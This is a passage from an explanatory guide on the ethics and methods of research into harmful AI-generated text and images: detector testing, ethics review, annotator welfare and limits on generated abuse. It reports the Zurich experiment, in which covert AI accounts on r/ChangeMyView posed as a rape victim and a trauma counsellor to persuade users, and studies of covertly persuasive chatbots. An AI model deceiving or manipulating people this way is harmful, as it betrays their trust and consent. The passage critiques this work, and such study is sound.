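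The Tech Coalition represents an industry that would prefer to keep high failure counts out of headlines, but its arithmetic is right. It advises readers to conclude less from a result when information about the method is missing, and that advice applies equally when a company boasts of a low count. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts, the severity of the failures, how the testers chose their prompts, and what the company changed afterwards. It should also identify which tests used lawful proxies, since their failure rates do not measure the failure rate for CSAM.

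### Examining a model without generating anything

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid both the illegal image and the proxy by reading a model's internal activity. Their method, Gaussian probing, is for adaptors, the small add-on files that specialise an image model. Image models of this kind, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The method uses the same process but never produces the picture:

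1. Attach the adaptor to the image model it was made for.
2. Draw a set of random noise patterns, called probes, from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).
3. Run each probe through the model's noise-removal steps without a prompt, and record the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, at chosen layers.
4. Average the activations over all the steps and all the probes, without ever decoding them into an image.
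5. Repeat this for many adaptors whose type is known, and train a classifier to tell the types apart by their averages.
6. Compute the same average for a new adaptor, and let the classifier predict its type.

The average that describes an adaptor is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) × [H̄(Δ; ν₁) + H̄(Δ; ν₂) + … + H̄(Δ; νₘ)]

where Δ is the adaptor, m is the number of probes, ν₁ to νₘ are the probes, and H̄(Δ; ν) is the model's activity for one probe, averaged over the noise-removal steps. The activity for a single probe depends heavily on the noise it started from. Averaging over many probes cancels out most of that variation and leaves the adaptor's typical effect on the model. If adaptors trained on abuse images shift the activity in a consistent direction, a simple classifier can find it.

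The team developed the method on lawful material. It trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varied the training settings at random, and used 1,024 probes for each adaptor. It repeated the experiment on three image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. The classifier separated the two types of adaptor almost perfectly. The researchers regard that result as an upper limit on its accuracy, because they had removed many of the differences that complicate the task on a real website.

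They also compared probing with a simpler method that trains a classifier directly on the adaptor's parameters. When they held back whole collections of pictures for the final test, the simpler method did better on two of the three models. But on those two models it could also tell one collection of harmless pictures from another, so it had partly learned to recognise the pictures' source rather than their content.

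An offender could exploit that kind of shortcut. Among about a thousand SDXL adaptors from the website CivitAI, those for adult content tended to change the model's parameters more. The researchers rescaled the test adaptors to hide this difference and measured each method's AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful adaptor above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The simpler method's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is good evidence that probing resists one easy disguise, but the researchers did not test others.

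The team had far fewer examples for CSAM: 18 specialised adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. They used 512 probes for each of the first two models but only 4 for FLUX, because the model is large and security rules limited their computing. The classifier caught every CSAM adaptor. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary adaptors on the first two models and 4.21% on FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adaptors for adult content, but some of these flags may be correct, since the adaptors could have been trained partly on CSAM.

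The perfect detection rates come from few examples. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 85%, and catching 74 out of 74 with one as low as about 96%. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. CivitAI reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a month. Among 100,000 ordinary adaptors, a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 1,000, and a rate of 4.21% would wrongly flag 4,210. Since moderators are not allowed to run the adaptors to check, a host should not treat a flag as proof. It could instead use the method to decide which uploads to hold back while it examines their descriptions and who uploaded them. The researchers say their result does not amount to near-perfect detection in real use.

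The safeguards around the study also make it harder to check. To avoid helping offenders, Suriyakumar and colleagues do not reveal where the CSAM adaptors came from or how they were verified, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the work. They reported the experiments on adult content partly to give readers other evidence that the method works, but they plan to delete those adaptors and pictures too. Others could still rebuild the adult-content experiment from the published description.

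Even research of this kind can come close to the legal limit. Some related methods adjust the probes to make the classifier more accurate. The team decided against this because probes optimised to distinguish CSAM adaptors from others might produce CSAM, and a court might treat the attempt as intent to generate it. Random noise avoids this problem because it isn't designed to produce anything.

All of this evidence comes from image models. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that examining models without generating output could also reduce how much hate speech human reviewers have to read, but they did not test a language model. Language models start from a sequence of tokens rather than random noise, so researchers would need to find a neutral input to replace the noise, then show that the resulting averages separate models trained on abusive text from others. Such a test would also miss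 many relevant models, because an ordinary language model may write abuse without anyone having specialised it for that. Because probing produces no text, it also can't supply the messages needed to train or test a detector.

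## Ethics review and the protection of people

A team that needs the messages themselves also needs people to read them, and most universities expect the team to submit its plan to a research ethics committee first. These committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, exist to protect the people whom researchers study. The Common Rule, the main US regulation, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. An invented message is not about a living individual, so a study that uses only generated text often falls outside this definition.

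The words "about whom" usually exclude annotators too, because their labels are information about the text. The same annotators doing the same work would become human subjects if a team studied whether women rate threats as more severe than men do.

### What an exemption can miss

In *The Social Stress Indicator (SSI)*, Combrink and Nogueira (2025) had ChatGPT write 3,000 social media posts, 1,000 at each of three stress levels, to test an automatic measure of public stress. They obtained ethical clearance and wrote that informed consent "was not needed" because the data was synthetic. That is right for the posts, which contained nothing about anyone's private life. But five experts also scored every post for anxiety, negative sentiment and three other qualities, a total of 15,000 readings, and the ethics statement does not mention them.

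The risk to them was probably small, because the prompts discouraged slurs and a researcher checked each post for profanity. But if a review board accepts "the data is synthetic" as a complete answer, it would have to accept the same answer for 3,000 synthetic suicide notes. It would then not ask who reads the notes, whether they caricature a group, or what strangers could do with them once they are made public, as the stress posts have been.

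The ban on profanity may also have affected the result. The automatic measure scored posts lower than the experts did, by an average of 0.025 for low-stress posts and 0.468 for high-stress ones, on a scale where anything above 0.4 counts as high. The measure relies partly on lists of emotional words, and angry people swear, so the ban may have removed some of the words most useful for detecting stress. Combrink and Nogueira did not test this.

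Exemptions also influence which studies researchers choose to do. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers rated ethics compliance as a 1.6 barrier to studying people, and researchers with a more social focus rated it 0.67. Both groups rated lack of time and money as bigger barriers. One interviewee had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, and another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Simulated participants are therefore cheap, and they need no consent forms, which makes them tempting even where real participants would give better evidence. Interviewees also described non-profits and companies that have no formal ethics review.

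### Who can be hurt, and a checklist for reporting it

Kirk and colleagues consider more people than the legal definition covers. They include the people who handle the text, the groups it portrays, and the groups a dataset leaves out altogether. Readers of the finished paper are also at risk, as are its peer reviewers, who may not have chosen the topic.

Researchers can become targets after publication. Kirk and colleagues describe a paper on online misogyny whose authors faced abuse, publication of their personal details, complaints to their funders and attacks from politicians. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to warn their institution before publishing, remove private contact details from the web, and turn down interviews likely to lead to hostile coverage.

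Their checklist, HarmCheck, has five items. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the university team testing a detector of abusive private messages.

| Item | What researchers report | In the team's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | The specific risks, who faces them, and how the team protected its members | Reading limits and support for the people who rated messages |
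| Preview | A clear content warning at least a page before the first harmful example | A warning that mentions threats and stalking |
| Distance | How the layout separates harmful examples from the authors' own words | Examples in grey type or under a watermark |
| Disclaim (optional) | Where the text came from, and corrections of any false claims | A label stating that a model wrote the message |
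| Respect | How the team removed slurs and identifying details and questioned demeaning terms | Placeholders instead of slurs and names |

"Disclaim" is optional because it matters most for misinformation, but a study of generated text should always include a disclaimer so that readers don't mistake an invented threat for a real one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that content warnings can reinforce harm, but they still think the benefits of warnings probably outweigh that harm.

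Researchers fill in most of the checklist when they write the paper, which is too late to protect annotators. A review board could ask for the first item before the work starts. The checklist also has no item on consent or deception, because it covers how researchers handle text, not experiments that use text on human participants.

### Protecting the people who read

Kirk and colleagues recommend briefing people on what they will read, checking in with them often, limiting their exposure, arranging psychological support, and debriefing them afterwards. They suggest offering both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, since some people will not tell a supervisor that they are struggling. If a laboratory cannot afford counselling, it can at least refer people to campus services. A team can limit exposure through active learning, in which software selects the texts whose labels would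 most improve a detector, so that people read fewer of them.

These precautions are sensible, but Kirk and colleagues did not test how much distress any of them prevents. They also concede that they cannot claim to have centred the views of annotators, who are often underpaid. A team that adopts the precautions should ask its annotators whether they help.

Briefing, support and regular conversations should have little effect on the labels, but masking could change them. Image moderators can work with blurred or greyscale pictures, whereas masking the offensive words in a message may hide what people are supposed to judge.

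Participants' right to stop can also affect the data. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which men and conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, and other research in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. If the people most disturbed by the messages leave first, ratings will be missing not at random, and those who remain may rate a severe message as moderate. Participants should still be free to leave, but the team can record which messages people skipped and compare the earlier ratings of those who left with the ratings of those who finished.

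Using an LLM judge spares people most of the reading. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a model label 1,532 persuasive comments for identity claims, appeals to authority and signs of biased reasoning. Two people checked a sample of 400 labels for biased reasoning, the hardest of the three to label. They agreed with each other least on whether a comment substituted emotion for argument. On that question, the model agreed closely with one of them (0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less with the other (0.72). An LLM judge can therefore end up applying one reader's threshold to a whole dataset.

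A team that relies on a model judge also loses the views of people who have experienced abuse. Kirk and colleagues cite scholars who argue that people who experience harm are best placed to define it. A woman whose former partner has stalked her may see a threat in the words "nice new car" that neither a model nor a graduate student would notice. A reasonable compromise is to let the judge label most of the material and ask a few well-supported people, including some with relevant experience, to rate a random sample.

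### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Jaidka and Ahmed were responding to an experiment that showed model-written text to people who had not agreed to take part. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 contributions. For the third, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas.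 The system wrote sixteen replies to each post, an LLM judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes.

The replies earned deltas 17% of the time in the first condition, 18% in the second and 9% in the third, compared with 3% for human replies. Some of the accounts also used false identities. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found some kind of claimed identity in 42.9% of the comments.

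The researchers read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless, but the wrong was in the false identity. A real survivor could have posted the same story without wronging anybody. A reviewer who looks only for harmful wording will tend to miss this kind of wrong.

#### Approval and reaction

The study went through ethics review. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the faculty's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators say the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments in their application to personalised ones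 without consulting the committee again. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said in a statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database,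 that the study had also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the accounts had impersonated. Most members of those groups were never on the forum, so no consent form could have covered them.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but by 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers later apologised.

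#### The researchers' defence

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports the researchers' argument that earlier experiments had used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and that people who have consented can't show how they would behave when a malicious actor secretly tries to persuade them. The researchers' accounts had posted 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, and the posters had asked for counterarguments. The researchers also told the moderators that the importance of the topic justified breaking the rules.

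Artificial settings can mislead. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, the kind most experiments use, moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

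But Velez and colleagues discovered this with people who knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. They list that knowledge as a limitation, since it may have made participants more guarded. Consent may therefore have made the study less realistic, but the researchers could still hide the topic and the timing, and they got a useful answer. The chatbot never raised the subject with four in ten of the group. The Zurich researchers could not have learned this about ordinary use from their design, because every post on r/ChangeMyView asks for an argument.

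The Zurich results are also weaker than they appear from the headline figures. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the rest. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. That rate, 7.7%, is less than half the rate in two of the study's three conditions, although the two counts may not cover the same comments. Because the accounts used false identities, a poster who awarded a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been persuaded by the argument or by the invented career. The draft also reports that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, but Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks.

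### Consent, deception and debriefing

Researchers can obtain informed consent without revealing everything. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, in which participants know that they are in a study but not what hypothesis it tests. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, participants knew that they would talk to an AI system about a fictional situation and that the researchers were withholding some details. Afterwards they learned what hidden incentive the chatbot had served. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but did not know whether they were arguing with a person or a machine. Researchers could use either design to answer part of the Zurich question without lying to participants.

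Debriefing matters most when the material could leave people with false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories. They obtained participants' consent, warned them beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and took everyone who had heard those arguments through a structured correction before they left. They did this even though the university's committee had classed the study as exempt, a US category for research that involves people but is low-risk enough to skip full review.

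*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a study with weaker protection. The researchers instructed an assistant to argue that experts were exaggerating the danger of a flood, and never told participants about the instruction. They considered the risk low because the city and its flood barrier were fictional. That is a good reason to allow the omission at the start, but a poor one to continue it once participants have finished. A short explanation at that point takes almost no effort and cannot alter the answers already given.

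Researchers can sometimes proceed without prior consent, and in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives her conditions for doing so. The study should carry only the risks of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. For research in a community, Hurst says researchers should also get permission from whoever protects it, as they would ask a school's administration before approaching its pupils.

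The Zurich study falls short of these standards. Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, and the researchers did not have the moderators' permission. They disclosed the experiment to the moderators but not to each person whose mind they had tried to change. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the invented identities if she had sat on the ethics committee. But the plan itself broke the forum's rules, and the committee knew that it did.

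Asking the moderators first might have led to a different study. They say they would have refused this one, but they told Retraction Watch they are happy to give data and help to researchers who approach them beforehand. A team could take old posts from the forum, generate replies, and ask consenting readers how convincing the replies are. The team would learn less about whether the original posters would have changed their minds, and would have to report that limitation.

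### What a board should ask about the 3,000 requests

The university team will not send its messages to anyone, so a board could decide that the study has no human subjects and approve it within minutes. It should put these questions to the team first:

1. **How much will people have to read?** If three people rate each of the 1,155 planned messages (385 per level), that makes 3,465 readings. If an LLM judge rates them all and three people check 100 from each level, it makes 900.
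2. **Can a rater stop without losing pay?** A student whose supervisor runs the project may not feel free to refuse, so somebody outside the team should handle withdrawals.
3. **Who looks after the helpline workers?** When they write the 40 severe messages, they may draw on calls that upset them, and they could reveal a caller's story without meaning to.
4. **Whom do the messages portray?** The model might make every stalker a foreigner, for example, so someone from the groups concerned should read a sample before the team uses it.
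5. **Could anyone mistake a message for a real one?** The platform's moderators might, if the team slipped test messages into their queue to see how they react. That would be an experiment on the moderators, and it would need their consent or a strong case for waiving it, followed by a debriefing.
6. **Which changes bring the team back to the board?** A less restricted model, a new target group or any contact with real users should require fresh approval.
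7. **Who can stop the study?** The Zurich committee told the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but it had no power to make them.

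## Setting limits on what the model may write

The law and the review board set bounds, but the university team still has to decide what its model may write within them. It could cap the severity of the messages, delete usable instructions, mask slurs and names, exclude real people and places, filter the output, have people approve it, or set a point at which generation stops. Each of these limits protects somebody, but some also change what a detector's score on the messages means.

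Kirk and colleagues distinguish harm that researchers seek out to study from harm they come across while working on something else. Banning insults takes nothing useful out of generated chats about holiday bookings, but it would remove some of the material that a team studying abuse needs. A team studying how threatening a message sounds can delete a working method for tracking somebody's phone, because the tone stays the same without it. A team studying whether a chatbot gives stalkers useful help has to examine that method. Whether a limit removes only danger, or also material the study needs, therefore depends on the research question, and a team shouldn't copy another study's limits unless it is asking the same question.

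### Severity and usable detail

Limiting the severity of generated text protects readers, and anyone a leak might reach, from the worst material. It also weakens construct validity, because "severe" then means only the worst text the rules allow, which can raise or lower a detector's score. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated dialogues about violence against women and girls at five levels of escalation, from ordinary conversation (0) to severe threats or violence (4). A detector trained on film dialogues flagged 37% of the dialogues at level 0, 56% at level 1, 94% at level 2, 99% at level 3 and all of them at level 4. A limit at level 2 would have excluded the dialogues this detector flagged most reliably and made it look worse than it was.

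The same figures suggest a way to choose a ceiling. A team can raise the severity one step at a time and stop when the detector's score levels off, because it would learn little from more severe text. This could fail if the most severe messages differ in kind, as a politely worded death threat does, so the team should also try a few expert-written examples from above the ceiling. A ceiling can also affect the testing of milder messages. In *ConVAWG*, a violent episode may lead to remorse and a period of calm before the abuse resumes. An apology means something different after a threat, and tests that stay below the ceiling would leave out that sequence.

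Deleting usable instructions protects people outside the study, and many studies lose little by it. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of the filters that check chatbots' replies, includes a set of generated harmful replies. The researchers checked that the replies were coherent, fitted their category and were explicitly harmful. They did not check whether factual claims, such as the lethal dose of cough syrup, were true, because a filter has to recognise the type of content, not its accuracy. But leaving facts unchecked is less safe than removing them, since some of the doses may be right. To find out how removal would affect the results, a team could replace the figures in a sample of replies with obvious dummies and compare the filter's scores on the two versions.

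### Slurs, names and settings

Replacing slurs with placeholders makes a text less painful to read, but it can spoil a test of a hate speech detector. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for these detectors, has separate tests for hate that uses slurs, slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, hateful swearing and harmless swearing. If a placeholder replaces every slur and swear word, the tests no longer show how the detector handles those words. Masking is also hard to do consistently. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), which surveyed 150 papers, found no clear definition of what researchers should mask. Many slurs are specific to one culture or have a neutral second meaning, so a team is likely to mask the familiar ones and miss the rest.

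Researchers can measure the effect of placeholders on existing text. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested whether replies opposing hate speech scored as toxic merely because they repeated the words they objected to. It removed quotations, replaced a list of slurs with "person" and recalculated the toxicity scores. The results did not change in any important way, probably because such mentions were rare. The same replacement could matter much more in a collection of severe abuse, where slurs are common.

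A team can avoid most of this problem by masking slurs for people but not for the detector. The team stores a code in place of each slur, and a program restores the word only when it passes the message to the detector. Raters who judge severity would still need the full text, but programmers and most other colleagues would not.

Banning the words outright is worse, because the model then has to write a different message. Generated abuse already uses few distinct insults, as Pletenev and colleagues found, and a ban would leave even fewer. Counting the distinct insults per thousand words, with and without the ban, gives a rough measure of the loss.

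A rule against naming real people protects people the model might otherwise threaten or defame. Replacing a real name with an invented one rarely changes the tone, but replacing the name of a group is riskier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Replacing the term with a blank could therefore change the score of an otherwise identical sentence.

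Invented people also have no history together unless somebody writes one. A stalker may frighten a woman by mentioning her sister's wedding, but a model that knows nothing about a sister will write something more generic. Lyu and colleagues therefore built invented relationships from public sources: victim statistics, prosecutors' definitions of offences and patterns from 410 British reviews of domestic homicides. They did not copy any one case, but they acknowledge that using public reviews still raises questions about the dignity and privacy of victims and their families.

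Their invented settings follow British law, support services and records of abuse, and they warn that the dialogues may fit other countries poorly. A team can estimate any loss of external validity by moving some of its scenarios to another country or platform and checking whether the result holds.

### Filters, human approval and stopping rules

An automatic filter stops the most obviously dangerous output before anybody reads it. However, the filtering services that Hartmann and colleagues tested missed hate in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. A collection filtered by such a service would keep much of the coded hate and lose some of the harmless text about minorities that researchers need for comparison when they test a detector.

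The problem is greater when the filter and the detector respond to the same words. Suppose a model writes 500 severe messages and the filter drops 100 of them. The detector would have caught 95 of those 100, and it catches 200 of the remaining 400, so its measured detection rate is 50%, although its rate on the full set is 59%. If the team instead kept only the messages the filter flagged as harmful, the measured rate would be too high. Running the detector on a random sample of the dropped messages would reveal either error, and nobody would have to read them.

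People can catch what a filter misses, such as a real address or a message that doesn't fit its label. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, selected conversations by what the transcript contained, because a risk written into a simulated patient's profile may never come up. It also excluded transcripts that gave no clear chance to judge the chatbot. That makes scoring easier, but real users are often unclear, so the test may be easier than real life. Approval also exposes people to the text. Two people can independently review a small sample and record why they reject each item. The team can then score some of the rejects to see whether leaving them out changed the result.

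Stopping rules keep a team from producing more material than it needs. An and colleagues ended each simulated grooming conversation after five turns in the final stage, in which the groomer tries to arrange a meeting, or after 151 turns in all. The best version of their system averaged 4.6 turns in that stage. Because the rule allowed no more than five, this average is almost no evidence of how long real groomers press for a meeting. A team should report such a cap next to any measure it affects.

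Across the whole study, the university team should keep to its 385 usable messages per severity level regardless of the detector's score. Stopping early because the score looks good, or continuing because it looks bad, would bias the result.

### ConVAWG: making selected messages harsher

Lyu and colleagues combined several of these limits in a collection of 6,171 dialogues from 200 invented scenarios. A dialogue has about 15 turns, and a scenario has about 31 dialogues, which may cover months of a relationship. They generated the collection in four steps:

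1. Write a scenario about an invented victim and perpetrator, based on the public sources.
2. Turn it into a timeline of five to eight main events, split each event into two to four smaller ones, and give every smaller event a date and an escalation level.
3. Have OpenAI's GPT-5.2 role-play the online messages around each event.
4. Rewrite a sample of the perpetrator's accusations, demands, threats and similar messages in harsher language, with more force at higher escalation levels.

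The fourth step does not change the victim's messages or the perpetrator's ordinary ones. Because this step is separate, a team could build and debug everything else on the milder dialogues. The researchers share the collection under a data-use agreement but provide the prompts and settings for the fourth step only on a justified request.

They also ran the process without that step, which directly tests the effect of limiting explicit language. The dialogues' average toxicity, on the 0-to-1 scale of the classifier Detoxify, fell by about three quarters, from 0.144 to 0.038. The quality ratings from three LLM judges hardly changed. One judge's average went from 4.62 to 4.54 out of 5, another's from 4.83 to 4.75 and the third's from 4.96 to 4.97.

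The milder dialogues may be just as realistic, since a controlling partner can do great harm while staying polite, and Detoxify is likely to give a low score to a calm demand to know where someone is. But the judges rated the dialogues for coherence, consistency and realism, not for how abusive they were. A team that checked its limits with such ratings alone would conclude that the limits had not harmed the data, even if they had removed most of the explicit abuse the team meant to study.

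Kazemi and colleagues used more specific measures in their study of bullying chats. They divided each chat into equal stretches and averaged the toxicity in each to show when hostility rose. They also counted how often each role commanded, accused, apologised or joked. The teenage bullies joked in 13.3% of their messages and Grok's bullies in 3.1%, although Grok's swore far more. A profanity count would miss such differences, so a team comparing text with and without a limit should look at several features, including ones the limit doesn't cover.

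Six women recruited through the online platform Prolific also rated the *ConVAWG* dialogues highly. Between them they covered the whole collection, giving it an average of 4.62 out of 5, and they agreed closely on the 379 dialogues that all of them read. They saw the scenario summaries but no real messages for comparison, so their ratings measure how plausible the dialogues seem to lay readers.

Evidence from outside the collection is weaker. Lyu and colleagues trained models on the dialogues to predict escalation, then used the models to predict which real online discussions would turn hostile. The best AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.643 for discussions between Wikipedia editors and 0.561 for r/ChangeMyView. Public arguments differ too much from abusive relationships for these results to show whether the dialogues are realistic.

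### A scam with cartoon characters

In Hoffman and colleagues' system, the user coaches a scammer's target. The team chose an OpenAI model as the scammer because it was assertive and sometimes ignored the user's feedback. Google's Gemini, which took advice better, plays the kind and trusting target. To limit how real the experience feels, the team used cartoon-style icons and bright colours that mark the exchange as a game, and left out audio and video calls and the long duration of many real scams. The team also asks participants whether they have been scammed before, because the simulation could stir up unwanted emotions.

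These limits suit a lesson on how scammers create urgency. They are less suitable for measuring whether people can recognise a scam, since participants already know that one of the characters is a scammer. They also leave out the weeks of friendly contact that make some scams work. The 2025 paper gives no number of participants and no learning results. The developers themselves assessed the simulated conversations positively, and they were still working on a quantitative evaluation.

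A simple experiment could measure how much, if at all, the cartoon framing weakens the training. Participants would consent to both versions, then half would train with the cartoon version and half with a plain one. A week later, everyone would sort scam messages from genuine ones in an ordinary inbox. If the cartoon group did about as well, there would be little reason to make the lesson more realistic.

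### Human-written messages in a fixed order

Researchers testing chatbots can write the user's messages themselves instead of generating them with a model. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), Peart, Hafner and Rocher wrote 25 messages in the voice of a young person asking for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend, cooking with what is in the cupboard and working out the rent. Every chatbot received the same messages in the same order, whatever it replied.

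The researchers inserted signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse into these messages. Three community mental health support workers, each with five to seven years' experience, proposed and revised the signs. Each of the 45 signs, five for each condition at each of three strengths, was meant to fall short of a crisis on its own. This limit on severity fits the research question, which is whether chatbots notice small signs that add up.

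The researchers presented each set of five signs both all at once, in the 21st message, and spread over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. An LLM judge then scored the chatbot's reply to the 21st message against the response that two of the support workers expected, which ranged from gently suggesting support to dealing with the person's safety before the task. The judge's labels agreed closely with a researcher's on 80 replies (0.93). Including a control version with no signs, the study covered more than 7,400 conversations.

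| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Because the wording was almost identical in both versions, Peart and colleagues could attribute most of the difference to the spacing. They had made small edits so that the five signs would read as one message. When they used the original wording instead, the difference remained for all six models but narrowed somewhat for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They could not have separated the effects of wording and spacing so cleanly with a freely generated user, who would have said something different in every conversation.

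The main drawback is that the user can't answer the chatbot. If the chatbot asks whether the user is all right, the next message may be about something unrelated, such as pasta. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had a language model check all 750 turns in 30 conversations. It flagged 55 as odd. One researcher reviewed those turns and judged none serious enough to affect the conversation.

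That check covers coherence, but the fixed script could also affect the scores. Only the reply to the 21st message is scored. A chatbot that suggested seeing a doctor at message 11, got no response and didn't raise it again would get the same score as one that missed the signs entirely. This can happen only when the signs are spread out, so it may exaggerate the gap. Scoring the strongest reply anywhere in the conversation would show whether it does, and by how much. The script also has only one voice, in English, and real conversations can run for weeks.

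Fixed messages work well for comparing chatbots or two wordings of the same message. They are less useful for learning how a conversation would develop, because that depends on how the user reacts.

### Two sets of limits for the 3,000 requests

Suppose the university team drafts two sets of limits for its detector test. Both stay within the law, exclude real people and use the same stopping rule.

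The strict set also bans slurs, swearing and threats of physical harm, and replaces every name with a blank. The targeted set allows insults and threats but bans usable detail, such as how to trace a phone or get into a locked flat. It gives every sender and recipient an invented name and a short history, and two people approve a random sample of the messages.

| Conclusion the team might want to draw | Strict set | Targeted set |
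|---|---|---|
| How well the detector catches belittling or controlling messages without swearing | Yes | Yes, if the team analyses these messages separately |
| What share of severe abuse by a model it catches | No, because the threats are missing | Yes, if readers agree that the messages are severe |
| Whether it depends on explicit words | No, because there is nothing to compare | Yes, by masking the words and running it again |
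| How it handles threats that rely on shared history | No | Partly, because the histories are short and invented |
| What share of real abusers' messages it catches | No | No, not without real messages for comparison |

The detector might catch 150 of the 385 messages requested as severe under the strict set (39%) and 300 of 385 under the targeted set (78%). If the team used only the strict set and described the 39% as performance on severe abuse, the platform might make the detector much more sensitive and start blocking ordinary quarrels. The 39% is still useful if the team describes it as performance on hostile messages without swearing or physical threats.

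The targeted set is more dangerous in one respect, because it leaves the team with hundreds of frightening messages. But the messages contain no working methods and are about invented people, so they would be of limited use to a stalker. The targeted set is the better choice for this study, though a team studying only subtle control could use the strict set and lose little.

### A pilot with 50 pairs

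Before committing to either set of limits, the team can have the model answer each of the 50 severe requests planned as a pilot once under each set, which gives 50 pairs of messages. The pilot should keep every pair, including those in which the limited version is no longer abusive, because those pairs show what the limits removed. The comparison of real and rewritten posts in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* did not keep every pair.

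Two helpline workers then each read all 100 messages in random order, without knowing which limits applied. They rate how severe each message is and whether a real person might send it, and they say what is missing. The 200 readings can be spread over several short sessions.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems, used a small expert check of this kind to compare two models that could play the teenager. Clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and GPT-5.4 Mini in 4 of 12, and the researchers chose Terra. Chance could easily produce a difference of three ratings, but that matters little when both models are usable and the team only has to pick one.

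Experts' comments can be more useful than their scores. An and colleagues showed excerpts from their grooming simulations to four professionals from law enforcement and universities. The experts recognised tactics such as building rapport and asking for secrecy, but found that the conversations moved faster and adapted less than real ones. The researchers had counted shorter conversations as a sign of efficiency in their own measures.

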